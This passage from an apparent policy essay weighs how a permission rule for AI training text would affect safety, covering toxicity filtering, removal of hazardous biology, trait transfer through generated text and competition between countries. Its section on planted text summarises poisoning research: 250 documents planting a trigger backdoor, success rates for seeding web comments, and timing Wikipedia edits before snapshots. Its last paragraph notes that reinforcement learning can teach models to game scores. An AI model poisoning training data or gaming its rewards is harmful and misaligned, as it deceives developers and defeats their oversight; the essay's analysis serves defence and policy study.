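Image and music generators are the most common examples of licensing that works. Adobe trained Firefly, the image generator it launched in 2023, on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and public domain works. The same year, Getty Images released a generator trained on its own catalogue. In music, Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Audio on about 800,000 recordings from a single stock-music library.

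These companies needed to collect much less data. CommonCanvas matched the quality of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from 2022, with about 70 million Creative Commons images, equal to roughly 3% of the web collection used for the earlier model. Adobe's library alone contains several hundred million items. Ownership of music is also concentrated. Three record companies control roughly two thirds of the recorded-music market, so a developer who signs with all three has most of the songs that customers would recognise. No text owner has a comparable share of what a language model needs.

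Owning a catalogue also made consent look simpler than it was. Adobe relied on the terms photographers had accepted when they uploaded their pictures to train Firefly, and some complained that they had never agreed to train a competitor. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some with tools from companies that had trained on unlicensed pictures. The CommonCanvas team used an existing model to caption its images, which raises the same problem.

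Picture generators also do a narrower job than language models. A picture generator can draw a convincing harbour without information about who owns the boats or how to register one, and it usually relies on a separate language model, often trained on web text, to interpret the request. A language model has to answer questions about such things, so gaps in its corpus lead to wrong answers. A closer comparison for text would be a specialised tool, such as a legal research assistant, in a field where a few publishers hold most of the material. Even there, developers usually start from a general model trained on the open web, as the National Library of Norway did with Google's Gemma.

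## Effects on safety

A permission rule would affect how safe models are as well as how capable. Here, a safety cost is a change that makes models more harmful, harder to control or harder for outsiders to check, and a safety gain is the reverse. The published comparisons of permitted and web text test skills such as science and programming, so most of the evidence on safety comes indirectly, from experiments in which researchers added, removed or planted one kind of text before training fairly small models.

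### Less abuse, more old prejudice

An open corpus probably contains much less abuse than a web crawl. The online discussions in the Common Pile come from Stack Exchange, GitHub and a support chat for the Ubuntu operating system, where people mostly talk about software, and Kandpal and colleagues also ran classifiers to remove toxic text. This comparison is an inference from the list of sources, because Kandpal and colleagues did not measure abuse in both kinds of corpus.

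Old books and newspapers contain their own prejudices. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sampled two million passages from Common Corpus, whose public domain texts come mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They had Llama 3.1 rate each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race, sex, religion and disability. Generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 on any one kind of prejudice. More passages scored above 0 for violence, partly because the model reacted to almost any description of a violent event. These rates are low, but the researchers checked the model against only about 15 hand-marked passages, and the ratings did not count slurs, by design.

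Toxicity filters designed for the web work badly on old text. One that Arnett and colleagues tried gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". A developer who relied on it would discard harmless war reporting and keep some politely worded racism. The Common Pile's toxicity classifiers were also trained on modern comments, so they probably have the same weakness. Arnett and colleagues trained a classifier for old text instead. They propose adding warnings to mildly offensive passages and having a model rewrite the worst ones, but that model may itself have been trained on text used without consent.

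### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Scientific papers, many of them medical or biological, make up about a third of the Comma mixture, and some of their content could help someone build a biological weapon. Requiring consent would not remove this content, and licences from academic publishers would add more. A developer would have to filter it out, as with any corpus.

The most direct evidence that filtering works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main corpus. For the last stage of training, a gentler version passed the flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only the worrying ones, which cut the share deleted at that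 stage from about 9% to 5%. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did little better than chance on the harder version of a hazardous biology test, which did not list possible answers, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of related papers. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. The safeguards added after pretraining weakened even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia text.

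Filtering has limits. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. *DETER* (2026) found that filtering held up less well against further training. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The two results are not directly comparable, because the ability to predict the next word of a paper is easier to recover than the ability to answer expert questions, and medical knowledge is much broader than the knowledge O'Brien and colleagues removed. Neither study tested a model near frontier scale.

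A developer also loses more by filtering when text is scarce. Removing 8% of a web crawl hardly matters, but a blocklist of biological terms would probably flag a larger share of a corpus that is one-third science. However, a licensed corpus arrives sorted by publisher and journal, so a developer could set aside a whole virology journal without a classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is the safer option while later safeguards remain weak, and that a developer could afterwards train the withheld material back in at reasonable cost. A developer could do this for a version of the model meant for vetted biologists.

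Developers of web-trained models also filter their data, so licensing is not the only way to get cleaner text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a pretraining corpus and leaves filters for other specific harms to future work.

### Why some toxic text may help

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies, such as insulting people, than on knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering appears more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar in image generators, which still made some unsafe pictures after a filter had removed every training image it flagged as unsafe.

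*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) even found an advantage in keeping some toxic text. The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, to which they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the correction did more damage to the model's general ability.

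| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal signals while it writes. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before steering but easier to correct. Weak steering left it less toxic than strong steering left the model trained without 4chan, and did much less damage. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents it more distinctly from everything else, so developers can suppress it without disturbing other abilities. The advantage began to shrink when 4chan made up more than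 10% of the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues think the same reasoning does not extend to dangerous knowledge. A model can produce rude text without precise information, but it cannot give the steps of a laboratory procedure it never learned. If they are right, a developer should filter hazardous biology strictly and toxic language lightly.

A corpus of permitted text could therefore contain too little toxic material. 4chan's users are anonymous, so a developer could hardly find them to ask permission. Prejudiced text from 19th-century newspapers might serve as a substitute, but Li and colleagues did not test it, and its style is very different from that of modern abuse. The effect of toxic training text may also be smaller in models with thousands of times more parameters, or in those that receive the much longer safety training used for commercial models. A developer short of toxic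 text might also be able to hire people to write some.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another option, adding passages to the training data that reflect on whether a text is safe. Models trained on these passages throughout pretraining and afterwards caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models trained on them only afterwards, but also raised slightly more false alarms.

How a corpus describes AI may also affect safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining text described AI positively behaved better than a baseline, and that the difference persisted through identical later training. Books published before 1929 contain almost nothing about AI, and recent novels and newspaper articles about machines turning on people are mostly under copyright. An open corpus might therefore have fewer such stories, but it would still include many openly licensed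 research papers on how AI systems could deceive their developers. It is not known whether having fewer of the stories or keeping the papers would affect a model's behavior more.

### Knowing where text came from

A developer that needs permission for each text has to record where it came from, which should make models easier to check. Someone who finds that a model repeats a false medical claim could search the corpus for the claim's source. Kandpal and colleagues note that unlicensed text makes it hard for developers to share their data, and that copyright complaints have forced people to take down datasets such as the Pile.

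The gain in openness is largest for openly licensed text, which anyone may republish. Commercial licences usually allow training but not publication, as with the Norwegian newspapers and the Dutch news articles. Developers could still publish a list of licensed titles and let auditors search the files. Permission is not strictly necessary, because FineWeb and Dolma are already public even though the writers never licensed their pages. A permission rule would remove a legal obstacle to openness, but developers could still keep their data secret.

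### Planted text

Knowing where training data comes from may also protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a corpus to change how a model behaves. The attacker may be trying to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from institutions including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much planted text it takes to put a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model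 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same at frontier scale, they would make up about one token in 43 million of an 18-trillion-token corpus. This is a long extrapolation, because that corpus is about 70 times larger than any Souly and colleagues used. It is also easy to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that follows pretraining, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some planted behaviours survived later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but the attacker in that study controlled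 0.1% of the corpus.

Planting text in training data through the open web looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training corpus. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage.

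When 0.1% of the training tokens came from planted text favouring one company over another, models with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the gap fell to about 3 points.

A permission rule would stop attackers from poisoning training data through comments, because a developer would need the commenters' permission. A book from an established publisher is also hard to poison, since an editor has read it and a named company has vouched for it. This is a gain for safety, although nobody has yet tested it by attacking a licensed corpus.

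Consent establishes who owns a text but not whether the owner is honest, and an attacker would gladly agree to training. MIT-licensed code and Wikipedia are among the main sources of open text, and anyone can contribute to either. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) notes that Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later. A collecting society open to self-published authors would have a similar weakness, because 420,000 tokens of poisoned text would fit in about three novels.

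Because the number of documents needed to poison a model is roughly fixed, a smaller corpus is no safer unless it keeps attackers out. A developer who goes through permitted text five or six times also repeats anything planted in it, so an attacker might need fewer planted documents. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

Publishing the corpus also has drawbacks. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study a public list of sources and practise getting past the published filters, and that they can more easily saturate small languages with planted text. Vetted sources could improve security more in a language like Norwegian, where licensed newspapers make up much of the good text available, than in English.

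Developers can get part of this protection without licences. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) considers collecting only from trusted sources, but warns that those sources may be unreliable and that good text is limited. A permission rule would push all developers somewhat towards trusted sources, even those who didn't care about poisoning.

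### Traits passed on through generated text

A developer who extends a permitted corpus with text written by another model may also import that model's attitudes. A reader could notice some of these. For example, a generator that avoids certain political subjects will write textbooks that avoid them. Planted claims can also remain after a model rewrites a text. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of their planted opinions kept their meaning after a model rephrased the page.

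Other traits may pass from one model to another through text in which a reader could not notice them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second copy of the model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models with harmful attitudes passed them on in the same way.

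*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested the case closest to rephrasing a licensed corpus. The researchers told a small OpenAI model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model checked that each paraphrase was faithful, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. Elephants and wolves gained only 2 or 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by almost as much.

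Inspecting the text would not have caught this. But the experiment trained an existing model a little further on text from a copy of itself, whereas a developer in pretraining starts from random parameters and often uses a generator of a different size or make. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a much weaker effect between different models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A copy of that model trained on the sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few per cent.

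Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning, and so about how far the danger extends. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share their starting parameters, though weak transfer from Qwen to Llama suggests this is not strictly true. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that changes only a small add-on to the model. If that is right, ordinary pretraining should be largely unaffected. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the harmful attitudes passed on this way as diffuse and modest in size.

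For a permission-only developer, hidden transfer is therefore a smaller worry than visible transfer, unless each generation of its models writes the text for the next. Developers already use generated text widely, so a generator's ordinary habits and mistakes have many chances to spread. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that errors can reinforce themselves when developers lose track of which text a model wrote.

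Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where generated text came from and testing the generator for unwanted traits. Both would be easier with a generator trained only on permitted text, because the developer would know the generator's whole history. Such a generator would also avoid passing on attitudes from another company's safety training, which the developer may not share and no writer in the corpus agreed to.

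### If some developers do not comply

Safety could also suffer if only some countries adopt a permission rule. Suppose the United States and the EU required permission and China did not. American and European developers would train on less text and pay for part of it, while Chinese developers would face no new limits. If the strongest models then came from developers with weaker safeguards, the rule would have made the world less safe, even if every model it covered became safer.

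How serious this is depends on the size of the handicap. Using only open text, repeated to fill a 10^26-operation run, handicaps the run about as much as halving its computation. Adding voluntarily licensed text reduces the handicap to the equivalent of losing about a fifth of the computation. If the computation in leading runs triples each year, which is an assumption, these handicaps amount to roughly eight months and two to three months of progress, respectively. The estimates account for the amount of text but not for the missing kinds of writing, and the handicap would be larger for the much bigger runs that may come in 2027.

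O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag the best closed models by six to twelve months. A loss of eight months could therefore erase much of a closed developer's lead, while a loss of two or three months would matter much less. Losing the lead would matter because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

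Little direct evidence shows that a rule would shift capability in this way, since neither the United States nor the EU has one. Capable competitors do exist outside both places, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Norway's National Library also fits the argument, because it built on Google's Gemma despite having a newspaper licence. But the argument holds only if the developers who ignore a copyright rule are also careless about safety, which is not necessarily the case.

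One reply is to apply the rule to every model sold in a market, so that developers who want customers there could not avoid it by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already takes a step in this direction. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a non-binding recital, meant to guide interpretation, extends this to models trained abroad.

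A licensing rule works only if regulators can find out what a model was trained on, and Alibaba disclosed nothing about the training data for its strongest recent model. The rule would also be hard to enforce against models that people download for free or that governments build for their own use. Some companies might stop selling where the rule applies.

Another reply is to give all developers the same tariff and the same limits on text, so that none gains on the others by taking more. A legislature could arrange this within one country, but doing so between countries would take an agreement. The existing copyright treaties are a weak basis for one because they leave each member a good deal of freedom over exceptions. A government worried about foreign competitors could instead soften the rule with extended licences, which would cut the handicap to a few weeks by the same calculation but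 would treat silence as consent.

Some people would welcome a shortage of training text as a safety gain in itself, because slower progress gives researchers more time to find dangerous behaviour and governments more time to prepare. This argument is reasonable if the slowdown applies to every developer. If it applies only to developers who comply with licensing requirements, they fall behind the others, and the safety gain depends on market-access rules or agreements that would get the others to comply.

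A shortage of text is also a poor way to slow AI development. Developers can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn high scores in ways its designers did not intend. The shortage is worst for everyday writing, so a permission rule would probably slow a model's progress in understanding ordinary life more than its progress in biology or programming, where the most serious dangers are.
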